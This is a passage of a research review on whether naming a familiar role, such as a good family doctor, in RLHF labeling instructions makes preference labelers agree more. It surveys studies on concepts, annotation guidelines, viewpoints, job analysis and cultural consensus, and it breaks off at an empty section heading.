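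Hampton and Passanisi tested whether people who describe a concept in the same way also apply it in the same way. The main analysis of their first study covered 20 students in Sicily and six categories, such as fish and vegetables. For each category, the students rated how typical 12 examples were and how important 12 features were, then repeated both tasks two weeks later. On average, a student's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with their own later ratings and at about 0.35 with another student's.

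The researchers then compared each student with every other student. Two students who rated the examples alike in the first session tended to do so again in the second, and so did two students who rated the features alike. But students who gave similar weight to a category's features were no more likely than others to rate its examples alike. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.09 when the researchers paired unrelated categories. They found no link between the two kinds of similarity across five samples.

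If the result carries over to roles, labelers could all describe a good doctor as careful and honest and still choose different responses about the tablets. Asking labelers to describe the role before they start would then be a poor check on whether their labels will match. A weak link could have escaped notice, though, because the measures of similarity were noisy and correlated at only about 0.3 between sessions.

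Labelers may also not realize that they picture different doctors. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half compared animals and half compared American politicians. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. The researchers estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of a common concept. Participants also overestimated how many people would agree with them. A labeler who makes the same mistake has no reason to ask what the developer means by a good doctor.

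Marti and colleagues' figure for agreement between people is harder to use because it isn't directly comparable with the agreement rates that developers report. It averages 50% and ranges from 33% to 62% across concepts. A simple rate of matching answers couldn't be as low as 33%, because when a large group chooses between two options, two people picked at random give the same answer at least about half the time.

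### Producing examples and judging them

Familiarity made a large difference in one experiment by Barsalou (1983) and no clear difference in a companion experiment. *Ad hoc categories* compared nine familiar categories, such as fruit and furniture, with nine that people rarely think about, such as things that can fall on your head and ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. Barsalou called the unusual ones ad hoc categories because people improvise them to suit a goal.

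In the first experiment of the pair, 20 students wrote down the first four examples that came to mind for each category. The 80 answers per category included an average of 20.3 different examples for familiar categories and 37.0 for improvised ones. On average, 84% of the students named the most popular example of a familiar category, compared with 56% for an improvised category.

In the companion experiment, students judged examples instead of producing them. Barsalou chose six answers from each category, ranging from popular to rare. Twelve new students rated how typical each answer was, and another twelve ranked the answers. The intraclass correlation for the ratings was 0.50 for familiar categories and 0.56 for improvised ones. Agreement on the rankings was 0.57 and 0.54, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

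Barsalou attributes the contrast to memory. People have thought about fruit so often that most of them quickly think of the same few examples, such as apples and oranges. They have no such established links for an improvised category, so they search their memory more haphazardly and find different things. When people are given examples, they only have to compare each one with their idea of the category, which they can do even if the category is new to them.

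Writing a demonstration is something like producing an example, and comparing responses is something like judging someone else's examples. If these analogies hold, a familiar role should do more to make demonstrations alike than to make labelers agree on comparisons, and an experiment limited to comparisons could miss the role's main effect. This is an inference from research on categories such as fruit and furniture, since Barsalou's students did not write or compare responses to users.

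One weak point in the inference is that the improvised categories may simply have been larger. There are more things that can float than kinds of fruit, and people choosing from a longer list will agree less often even if they know both lists equally well. Barsalou answers this by counting how many students gave each example. If category size explained the whole gap, there should be fewer examples at each higher level of popularity. Instead, familiar categories had an average of 1.21 examples that at least 16 of the 20 students gave, and only 0.77 that between 11 and 15 students gave. Improvised categories had none in the top group. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some of the gap between 20.3 and 37.0, but the data don't show how much.

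The argument also relies on a weak match between Barsalou's categories and labeling instructions. The word "helpful" is at least as familiar as "doctor". Few people have a stored answer to what a family doctor would say about stopping blood-pressure tablets, so they may have to improvise that answer too.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is relevant to how to phrase a question about a role. Twelve students saw eight improvised categories with six items each. They circled the items that belonged, then ranked all six from best example to worst. Five borderline items split the students about seven to five on average. One was whether moving to Reno counts as a way for someone in Las Vegas to escape the Mafia. The students disagreed about where to draw the line, but their agreement on the rankings was as high for the sets with borderline items (0.92) as for the sets without them (0.88).

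A developer might therefore get more agreement by asking which response is closer to what a good doctor would say than by asking whether a good doctor would say it. But the high figures partly reflect easy items, such as getting convicted for murder, which is clearly a bad way to make friends. When Barsalou looked only at items that clearly belonged to a category, agreement on their order fell to 0.54. Two competent responses to the same patient are probably more like those items.

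### Adding a purpose

If people disagree because an instruction gives no context, adding context should reduce the disagreement. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this idea with students at the University of Chicago. Three groups of 20 decided whether 24 items, many of them borderline, belonged to each of eight categories, including vegetables, sports, tools and furniture.

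One group received no purpose for the task. A second read about everyday purposes, such as sorting a department store's stock so that staff could find things easily. A third read about technical purposes with more at stake. For vegetables, they imagined sitting on a panel helping a government agency draft a regulation for farmers.

The researchers measured disagreement as the share of answers that went against the majority for that item. Disagreement was 18.6% without a purpose, 17.1% with an everyday purpose and 18.0% with a technical one, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had a better than 97% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the group without a purpose and the others, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a benefit of a point or two could have gone undetected. Disagreement reached about 35% on the most borderline items,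 so there was plenty of room for it to fall.

A purpose didn't make individuals more consistent either. When the students repeated the task three to four weeks later, they gave the same answer 90% of the time without a purpose, 91% with an everyday one and 89% with a technical one.

The students may have skimmed the scenarios. In a second experiment, Hampton and colleagues had 40 new students explain each scenario aloud and think for a minute about how they would decide. Disagreement was again 17% with the everyday purposes, but with the technical ones it was 21%, up from 18% in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that students who thought hard about a regulation may each have devised a different rule. The increase is uncertain, because it was only marginally significant when the researchers analyzed it by participant. Still, asking labelers to think carefully about a job they don't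 know could plausibly make them disagree more.

These results are evidence against the general idea that context produces agreement, but weaker evidence against the idea that familiar roles do. The scenarios described purposes, and although some also gave the students a job to imagine, few students would know how an adviser on agricultural regulation thinks. The categories were also familiar, and Hampton and colleagues conclude that people rely on a shared default idea of a vegetable or a tool whatever the purpose. A role could increase agreement more if labelers have no comparable default for "the more helpful response". It is unclear whether they have one, but they agree on roughly 72% of ordinary preference comparisons, which suggests that they share at least something.

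One scenario did behave as predicted. For tools, disagreement was 17% among students who imagined sorting a department store's stock, compared with 24% among those given no purpose and 20% among those given a technical one. The department store group was also more consistent when repeating the task. Hampton and colleagues think this is because students already knew how department stores arrange their goods. These students were also less likely to count refrigerators and dishwashers as furniture, presumably because they knew that stores sell them in a different department.

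This is the paper's most encouraging result for familiar roles, because a setting people knew well seems to have reduced disagreement when unfamiliar purposes did not. But it comes from only one of eight categories, and the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the data. Disagreement about furniture hardly changed, at 18% in the store scenario and 17% without a purpose.

The store scenario also led students to answer a slightly different question. Their task was to design a stock list, which didn't require them to follow the layout of the shop floor. Labelers with a family doctor in mind might similarly agree with each other while judging a written response by how closely it resembles a conversation in a doctor's office.

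### Judging from someone else's viewpoint

A person's viewpoint can change judgments far more than these purposes did. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, describe a 1984 study in which Barsalou and Sewell asked American undergraduates to rate examples of categories from various points of view, such as that of a French person, a business person or a housewife. Students who took the same viewpoint agreed with each other, but ratings of the same category from different viewpoints had little in common. In an example Scott gives from Barsalou's research, students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks from a Chinese one.

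The type of judgment probably explains part of the contrast with the experiment on purposes. Barsalou and Sewell's students rated how good an example was, whereas the Chicago students decided whether an item belonged at all. *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings* (Caplan and Barr, 1988) compared these two judgments directly. Its 31 participants rated pairs of items in two contexts. For instance, they rated a ferry and a raft after reading about boys exploring a stream, and again after reading about cars that had to reach an island. When the context changed, an average of 77% of participants changed their minds about which item was the better example, but only 37% did so about which was more clearly a member of the category.

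The scoring may exaggerate this gap because Caplan and Barr did not count a tie as a change of mind, and two obvious members of a category could easily tie at the top of the membership scale. The result still matters for labeling because labelers comparing responses judge which one is better, not whether each counts as a response. A role may therefore affect comparisons more than the experiment on purposes suggests.

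Medin and Shoben report agreement within each viewpoint, but they don't report whether it was higher than among students who judged from no particular viewpoint. Their study therefore shows that a group can adopt a new standard and still agree, but not that adopting one increases agreement.

Scott raises a different objection, that the students' concept of a bird may never have changed. They may have put together a new concept, "bird from a Chinese point of view", and judged the examples against that. The objection matters for theories of memory but much less for labeling, since a developer who names a role wants labelers to apply a different standard. But it raises doubts about how familiar that standard is. Labelers who know what a doctor is may still have to construct a doctor's view of each new question, and they may construct it differently from one another.

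American students who agree that peacocks are typical birds for Chinese people may only share a stereotype of China. Some evidence suggests that people can do more than repeat a stereotype. *Barsalou* (2012), a blog post about Barsalou's research, reports that students and professors gave different ratings but people were surprisingly good at reproducing another group's ratings. Its author suspects that the result depends heavily on details of the test materials.

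Stereotypes could affect the doctor role too. Barsalou observes that the criteria for being a medical doctor are well defined, but someone who fits the stereotype of a doctor's personality may seem a better example of one. Labelers could likewise favor the response about the tablets that sounds more like a doctor, for example because it is brisk and confident, even if the other response gives better medical advice.

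Research on first impressions suggests how much agreement a stereotype can produce by itself. In Kenny's (2021) mathematical model of these judgments, with its standard values, two people who rate the personalities of strangers on sight agree at a level of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. All of that agreement comes from stereotypes about appearance that the raters share. Kenny estimates that these stereotypes correlate at only 0.36 with the strangers' actual personalities.

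Agreement rises to about 0.40 when the raters know the person well, and by then it comes from the person's real traits. Most of the rise happens early. Kenny explains that after that, raters agree more because they know the person better, but less because they rely less on shared stereotypes, so total agreement changes little. Similarly, if a developer taught labelers what family doctors actually do, the labels might become much more accurate while the agreement rate barely changed.

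## Experiments with roles, viewpoints and guidelines in labeling

No published experiment appears to test the agreement claim directly by comparing a familiar role with an abstract instruction. The closest experiments vary something related, such as the amount of guidance or the person whose feelings the labelers judge. They test parts of the argument for familiar roles, but most change more than one thing at a time.

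### Detailed guidelines and a short definition

Written guidelines can greatly increase agreement among labelers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and could follow a link to detailed criteria. The third group answered the same question as the second but saw only a short definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

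| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If three of 20 labelers dissented on every post, agreement would be 73%, about the level in the groups without guidelines. If only one dissented each time, agreement would be 90%, and the group with guidelines exceeded that. The figures imply chance agreement of about 0.67 to 0.71 in all three groups, so lopsided labels don't explain the gap in kappa.

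The posts that labelers disagreed about did not differ systematically between the group with the short definition and the group with the personal question. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views, even when they are asked about criteria.

This result is discouraging for instructions that only name a role. The third group had a familiar term, "hate speech", and a definition, but its members agreed no better than people consulting their own feelings. Labelers who read only "a good family doctor" might likewise consult their own idea of good advice and attribute it to the doctor.

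The analogy has limits because people argue about what counts as hate speech, and they may have a more settled idea of what a doctor does. The task also required a yes or no, and people who rank items similarly can still choose different cutoffs, as Barsalou's students did. Detailed criteria can set a shared cutoff, but labelers who compare two responses don't need one. Guidelines might therefore help them less, and a short instruction might work better for them than it did for the third group.

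Two features of the experiment may also have widened the gap. Röttger and colleagues asked the group with guidelines, but not the group with the short definition, to judge objectively and disregard their personal feelings about a post. Some of the rise in agreement could therefore come from the request to set opinions aside, which is also part of a role instruction when labelers have to say what someone else would say. The researchers also chose only posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one. On clearer posts, people can agree very often with minimal guidelines, so detailed ones have less room to raise agreement.

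Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a choice they think every developer should make. In descriptive annotation, labelers give their own views, so the data record a range of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, all labelers apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. An instruction to judge by what a good family doctor would say fits neither description well, because labelers must set their own views aside but still rely on their own idea of what such a doctor would say.

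When labelers with written guidelines disagree, the developer can check whether someone misapplied a rule or the rules have a gap, and then correct the mistake or fill the gap. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. If labelers are instead asked what a doctor would say about the blood-pressure tablets and they disagree, the developer has no guidelines to correct and may end up writing some.

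Guidelines take work to write, and labelers need time to learn and consult them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, leaked by a whistleblower in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines leave some cases to labelers' personal judgment. A role might be most useful in those cases, but Röttger and colleagues did not test roles and guidelines together.

### A more precise question

A short instruction can be precise. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked crowd workers to mark the important words in short texts, such as the words in a film review that showed whether the critic liked the film. They used 100 sentences from reviews and 100 common-sense questions, and three workers labeled each text under each instruction.

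Four of the instructions were vague, asking for words or parts that "support" the sentiment or answer, or that are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth was about as short but included a test. Workers were to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment or answer. Two more versions combined a vague instruction with four worked examples.

For the reviews, the removal test produced the highest agreement of any instruction. The examples did not raise agreement, but they changed what people marked. On average, workers marked 45% of the words after seeing examples with long phrases, 36% after seeing examples with only the key words, and 21% with the removal test.

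Most of these patterns disappeared for the common-sense questions. Chiang and Lee suggest that workers had less to disagree about because these questions were shorter and drew on shared knowledge. If so, a familiar role might also make little difference on questions where labelers already agree.

Labelers can apply the removal test by imagining the review without a word, just as they can apply a role by imagining a doctor giving the response. But the removal test requires only the review, while the outcome of the doctor test depends on which doctor the labeler imagines. The result for examples also suggests that a developer who illustrates the role with a few sample answers from a doctor may shift the labels toward those answers without making labelers agree more.

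Chiang and Lee chose texts with clear answers and, for this part of their research, hand-picked workers who had done well on similar tasks. Careful selection matters because a role in the instructions can't help labelers who don't read them. In an earlier round, Chiang and Lee accepted workers who had at least an 80% approval rate on previous jobs. Those workers marked no words in about 17% of their submissions on the common-sense questions, even though the researchers had warned in the instructions that they would reject such submissions.

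### Judging the writer's feelings or one's own

A role instruction asks labelers to judge from a point of view other than their own. *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) found no sign that doing so lowered agreement among people rating the emotion in sentences. One version of the survey asked what emotion the author expressed. Another asked what emotion the sentence conveyed, without mentioning a person, and a third asked how the labelers themselves felt after reading it.

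The researchers ran each version on 40 sentences from film reviews and 40 from a mixed collection of general English, including news headlines. They recruited 80 people for each of the six surveys and dropped about a third of the responses because the participants had made large errors on practice questions. Participants used nine-point scales to rate how positive the emotion was, how excited the person seemed, and how much in control the person seemed.

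The table gives two measures of agreement, correlation and error, averaged across the scales. Both compare one labeler's ratings with the mean of everyone else's. A higher correlation or a lower error means more agreement. The error is in points on the scale.

| Viewpoint | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: error | General English: correlation | General English: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.53 | 1.41 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
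| Text | 0.41 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 1.49 |
| Reader | 0.40 | 1.66 | 0.36 | 1.58 |

On the reviews, people agreed most about the writer's feelings, and the advantage was statistically significant on all four of Buechel and Hahn's measures. On general English, the writer and text viewpoints produced similar agreement, and the difference between the best viewpoint and the next best was not significant on any measure.

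Averaging makes agreement look higher than it is between two individuals, as it did in the early research on concepts. If all the labelers were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.53 with the mean of about 50 others would imply a correlation of about 0.29 between two labelers, and a correlation of 0.40 with that mean would imply about 0.17.

The kind of text probably explains why the ranking changed. The review sentences came from Rotten Tomatoes, which classes each film as "fresh" or "rotten", and Buechel and Hahn suspect that the site picks clearly favorable or clearly hostile excerpts. The ratings of these sentences formed two peaks, whereas ratings of emotion usually form one. Readers can easily tell how a critic feels from such an excerpt, but those who haven't seen the film may react in many ways or hardly at all. A typical sentence of general English gives fewer clues to its author's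 feelings. Buechel and Hahn didn't test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

The writer viewpoint also produced average ratings further from neutral in both collections. A wider spread can raise a correlation even if individual ratings are no more precise. That can't be the whole explanation for the reviews, because the writer viewpoint also had the lowest error there.

The film critic is arguably a familiar role, since most people know that critics say whether a film is good. But the instructions never mentioned critics, and the sentences contained evidence of how their authors felt. In the tablets example, the text contains evidence about the patient but almost none about the doctor, whose answer labelers have to imagine. Labelers might therefore agree more about how the patient feels than about what the doctor would say.

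Buechel and Hahn ran the surveys one after another rather than assigning people to viewpoints at random, so different kinds of people may have been available for each survey. However, they cite an earlier experiment by Mohammad and Turney with a similar result for single words. People agreed more when asked whether a word is associated with an emotion than when asked whether it evokes one. In both studies, agreement tended to be lowest when the question was about the labeler's or reader's own reaction. Asking labelers to choose the "more helpful" response may prompt such a reaction, and a role might help simply by directing attention away from it.

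### Judging as an unfamiliar person

Taking another person's viewpoint worked much less well in the pilot for *EMPA*, where annotators struggled to judge as personas they didn't understand. They first had to study a card describing the persona's main concern, traits and current state of mind until they could respond consistently as that person. Then they read a conversation and asked themselves, "Would I, as this persona, feel understood and supported?" They scored each turn on whether the model had picked up unspoken meaning, seemed emotionally accepting, and gave concrete help.

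The project's characters are described in detail. One has quit her job to study for an entrance exam and hopes to become an investigative journalist. Her story includes a former classmate's homemade star projector and an argument with her parents about job security. If annotators in the pilot had similarly full descriptions, their trouble suggests that detail can't always replace familiarity. For example, an annotator can read on a card that someone has a rare disease and still not know which remarks that person is tired of hearing.

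However, this is weak support for familiar roles. *EMPA* reports no agreement figure for the pilot, and there was no comparison group of annotators who judged as familiar personas. Annotators might have disagreed as much about an ordinary office worker, because people with the same job can find the same remark comforting or patronizing. Some of the difficult personas also had extreme traits, such as profound self-loathing, which may have caused as much of the difficulty as unfamiliarity did. The pilot was probably small too, since the project thanks six people for all its annotation and human evaluation.

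The pilot's task also differs from judging by a doctor's standard, because its annotators had to predict a private feeling that only the persona could confirm. The question of what a good family doctor would say has a more public answer, since doctors share training and professional rules. *EMPA* suggests that reliable labels would require people who actually match each persona. For a doctor role, that would mean hiring doctors, and then the name of the role might add little.

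### Beliefs about the system being trained

A role can also affect labels by changing what labelers think the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people choose between two pieces of behavior partly by imagining what the system would do next. They use the reward model's formula, but they replace each response's score with the advantage of a piece of behavior multiplied by α, a number that controls how consistently labelers choose the option they value more. The advantage is how much better the behavior is than what the system would usually do in the same position, assuming the system will carry on as well or as badly as the labeler expects.

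Suppose a self-driving car can overtake a slow vehicle or wait behind it. Overtaking gains one point if the car completes it safely and loses one point otherwise, and waiting scores zero. Two labelers who both accept this scoring can still disagree about what the car should do. One who expects overtaking to succeed 60% of the time values it at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and prefers it, while one who expects it to succeed 40% of the time values it at −0.2 and prefers waiting.

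Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a car's skill change preferences. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake successfully. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then wrote about which skills the car still needed to learn. The third group saw no video. The researchers told all three groups that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

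Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, and the two clips in a pair had the same route and duration. One showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, such as overtaking on a single-lane road. The other showed slower, more forgiving driving, such as staying behind a slow car.

The people who had seen the crash leaned more toward the cautious clips than those who had seen the competent driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crash had the more cautious average would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group without a video fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

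The filtering makes this result less secure than the p-value suggests. Dandekar and colleagues kept only participants who passed two attention checks and said they were extremely confident in those answers. They then randomly removed eight of the remaining 146 people to make the groups equal at 46, and analyzed only the comparisons on which people reported extremely high confidence. All of this happened after participants had seen the videos, so if a video changed how confident people felt, the filter could have created some of the difference between the groups.

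The study measures how the average preference moved and doesn't report how often people in the same group agreed. It still suggests one way a role could affect agreement. Labelers who read only "choose the more helpful response" may have very different ideas of how capable the model is, and a description that gave them the same idea could make their choices more alike, as in the overtaking example. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about a system's known limits or showing them its current behavior from time to time, but didn't test whether either step increases agreement.

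A doctor role could give labelers the same wrong idea. A family doctor who suggests cutting down on blood pressure tablets can measure the patient's blood pressure a week later and change the plan, but a chat model usually can't. Labelers who imagine the doctor might agree on the direct response, even though it is reasonable only with follow-up that the model usually can't provide.

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to show how such mistakes can lower an agent's performance. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into a cliff square, and simulated labelers made assumptions about how often it moved at random. An agent that never moved at random had an average return of 7.92 when the labeler assumed this, and 1.71 when the labeler assumed it moved at random 30% of the time. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with a labeler who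 assumed it never did (3.11) than with one who knew the true rate (1.47).

### Knowing a job and knowing its name

Labelers who are given the name of a role have to rely on their own knowledge of it. Research on job analysis, in which people rate what a job involves and requires, gives some idea of how much that knowledge matters. In *Behavioral specificity and reliability in job analysis and job specification* (1991), a Virginia Tech thesis, people with extensive, some, and little or no knowledge of a job filled in two questionnaires, one about the behavior the job involves and one about the traits it requires.

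Raters with little or no knowledge of the job gave ratings that were less consistent with one another than the experts' were, as earlier studies had also found. This supports the idea that familiarity helps, and it suggests that knowing which job they are rating doesn't make up for raters' lack of knowledge about it. But the three groups probably differed in other ways too. Experts may also care more about the questions or understand the vocabulary better.

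The thesis also predicted that people would rely heavily on stereotypes when rating the traits a job requires, but found little evidence that they did. That counts somewhat against the theory that a role's name makes people agree by calling up a shared picture. Other research fits the theory better. *Inferential judgment in the employment interview*, a Texas Tech thesis, describes work by Douglas Jackson and colleagues in which different raters linked the same personality traits to a given occupation.

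These findings may be compatible, because labelers can agree on a doctor's character without knowing what a doctor does about a borderline blood-pressure reading. They might then agree about the tone of a response but disagree about its medical content.

People who do the job can also disagree. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* examined how far job holders agreed about which skills and other attributes mattered in their work. Their length of service, the complexity of the occupation and the abstractness of the items made little difference to agreement. The most likely explanation, according to the study, is that a single job title covered groups of people who did meaningfully different work. "Family doctor" may be such a title, since a doctor in a remote village may adjust a patient's tablets by phone, while one in a city clinic may insist on an appointment.

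Breaking the judgment into parts may improve accuracy more than agreement. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, another study of job analysis, found that detailed ratings of separate behaviors came closer to an outside analysis of the job than broad overall ratings did. But it found agreement inadequate for every type of rater and questionnaire. The Virginia Tech thesis found only marginal support for the idea that specific items about behavior produce more reliable ratings than general ones. Neither study found an effect as dramatic as the one detail had on the labeling of hateful posts.

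### Separating familiarity from detail and expertise

None of these designs isolates the effect of a role's familiarity. The table lists what each one varied and what else might explain its results.

| Study | What varied | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Amount of guidance | Length, and a request to disregard feelings |
| Chiang and Lee | Precision of the question | A change in what counts as important |
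| Buechel and Hahn | Viewpoint | Clearer evidence about some people's feelings than others' |
| *EMPA* | Nothing, since all annotators judged as personas | Extreme personas and the difficulty of judging feelings |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Belief about the system's skill | Loss of less confident answers |
| *Behavioral specificity and reliability in job analysis and job specification* | Raters' knowledge of the job | Expertise and interest |

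Detail is the hardest of these to separate from familiarity. If a role works by bringing unstated priorities to mind, a short instruction that names a role may have the same effect as a long one that spells out the priorities. Suppose a developer finds that labelers agree more when asked for "what a good family doctor would say" than for "the more helpful response". The increase may come from the doctor's familiarity, or from the added information that the response should be medically careful, in which case asking for medically careful responses might have worked just as well.

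An experiment could separate the two with four instructions for the same pairs of medical answers:

| | Role not named | Role named |
|---|---|---|
| No written priorities | Choose the more helpful response | Choose the response closer to what a good family doctor would say |
| Written priorities | Choose the response that better follows this list | Choose the response closer to what a good family doctor would say, using this list of the doctor's priorities |

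If the name works only by reminding labelers of priorities, it should raise agreement in the first row and have little effect in the second, where everyone already has the list. If it raises agreement in both rows, labelers are getting something from the role that the list leaves out. If it lowers agreement in the second row, they may be following their own idea of a doctor over the written priorities.

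Another group could receive the same list under the name of a job that few people know. This would show whether the role has to be familiar or whether any job title makes labelers take the list more seriously. Running the experiment with both practicing doctors and lay people would separate familiarity from expertise, since nearly everyone is familiar with doctors but few people have their training.

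If the effect is modest, such an experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose two people label each pair, and the true agreement rates are 72% with the abstract instruction and 77% with the role. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,200 pairs under each instruction, even if every pair were independent. In practice the same people label many pairs, so the researcher would also need many labelers. Otherwise the result might only reflect the habits of a few people.

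## How ideas of a role differ between cultures and groups

Two groups of labelers can both know a role well and still expect different things from it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the relationship between doctor and patient has changed in recent decades, from the doctor knowing best to the two deciding together. Labelers thinking of the older relationship might want the response about the blood-pressure tablets to tell the user firmly to keep taking them, while others might prefer a response that sets out the options and asks what the user wants. Labelers could agree closely within each group even though the overall agreement rate looked mediocre.

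### Testing whether people share one idea

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the answers themselves. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) offered a solution now known as cultural consensus analysis. It uses the pattern of agreement between people to infer both the group's shared answers and how well each person knows them.

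The method assumes that each question has one correct answer for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Each person knows the shared answer with some probability D, called their cultural competence, and otherwise guesses. If a question has two possible answers, the probability that persons 1 and 2 give the same one is:

P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

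Therefore, D₁D₂ = 2 × P(match) − 1. We can't calculate two competences from one match rate, but we can calculate three competences from the three match rates among three labelers. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 match on 86% of items, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so labeler 1 has a competence of 0.9. Labelers 2 and 3 have competences of 0.8 and 0.6.

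With more people, researchers find the best-fitting competences by factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlations. This also tests whether the group shares one set of answers. If it does, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and almost nobody should have a negative competence. Researchers commonly require the first factor to be at least three times as large as the second.

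Romney and colleagues applied the method to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the diseases by whether they called for hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. To check whether they had mixed two cultures, the researchers analyzed the other 12 people alone, but again found no single factor.

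*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* treats a ratio below three to one as a sign that a group has more than one "correct" definition. The Guatemalan result suggests that people may instead share no definition at all. A developer would need to know which is true, because separating labelers into groups helps only if the members of each group agree with one another.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students a general knowledge quiz with 40 questions. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the answer key, and it identified the correct answer to 39 of the questions. It got a question about the film *Spartacus* wrong because most students mistakenly believed that its star was named Burton. The method would also miss a mistaken belief about doctors if most labelers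 shared it.

### Health workers and patients

*Physician professionalism*, a study of emergency doctors, comes close to testing the running example. Hoonpongsimanont, Sahota and colleagues (2018) asked 288 people at two American hospitals to rank 39 cards by importance to a doctor's professionalism. The cards described qualities such as respect for patients, technical skill and wearing a white coat. The table shows the ratio of the first factor to the second in each group.

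| Generation | Health workers | Ratio | Patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 179 | 6.72 | 24 | 2.77 |
| Generation X | 47 | 4.23 | 14 | 2.19 |
| Baby Boomers and older | 10 | 3.39 | 14 | 3.01 |

The health workers, who included medical students, met the standard for consensus in every generation, but the patients did not meet it in any. The oldest patients narrowly passed the three-to-one test, but one of the 14 (7%) had a negative competence score, and the researchers' limit was 5%.

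This suggests that nearly everyone can be familiar with a role, even if mainly the people who work in or around it agree on what it means. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 28 people per group, and no patient group was that large. Participants also ranked general qualities, and people who rank those differently could still choose the same response to a patient.

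The study shows more clearly that combining groups can hide a lack of consensus in one of them. When Hoonpongsimanont and colleagues analyzed all the Millennials together, the ratio was 5.94, well above the threshold. Health workers made up 179 of those 203 people, so the patients' lack of consensus barely affected the result. A developer's combined figures could likewise hide a small group of labelers with a different idea of a role.

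### A workforce drawn from two groups

Suppose a developer hires equal numbers of labelers from two groups and asks them all which response is closer to what a good family doctor would say. Labelers from the same group agree 85% of the time, and labelers from different groups agree 55% of the time. In a large workforce, two randomly chosen labelers are about as likely to come from the same group as from different ones, so overall agreement is:

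0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.70

Hiring more people in the same proportions doesn't raise overall agreement above 70%. It is about 68% with five labelers from each group and just under 70% with fifty from each. Hiring 90% of labelers from one group raises it to about 80%, even though no one's views have changed.

A rate of 70% could also come from a uniform workforce whose members all share one rather loose idea of the role. Reporting agreement by group distinguishes the two cases:

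| | Within group 1 | Within group 2 | Between groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideas of the role | 85% | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| One loose idea | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Two developers with these workforces could report the same agreement rate and train quite different reward models. If labelers in the divided workforce choose their own group's favored response with the same probability on every item, the 85% agreement rate within groups implies a probability of about 0.92, and the 55% rate between groups implies that the groups favor different responses on about 43% of items. On those items the combined labels split evenly, so the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is zero. Either group's labels alone would give a gap of about 2.4 in favor of that group's choice. In the uniform workforce, about 82% of labelers choose the favored response on every item, and the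 gap is about 1.5.

Cultural consensus analysis can also detect the divided workforce. After the correction for guessing, agreement is 0.70 within groups and 0.10 between them. For two large, equal groups, the ratio of the first factor to the second is (0.70 + 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or about 1.3, which is below the three-to-one threshold for a single culture. But that threshold is lenient. If agreement between the groups were 68% instead of 55%, the ratio would be about 3.1 and the workforce would pass as one culture, even though the groups would still favor different responses on about a quarter of items. A developer who uses the ratio should therefore also report agreement by group.

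Both checks require labelers from different groups to judge the same items. If a developer sends one batch to one country and a second batch to another, agreement will look excellent, at 85% in each batch, but the developer will train the reward model on labels based on two conflicting ideas of a doctor.

### Feelings about the same role in different countries

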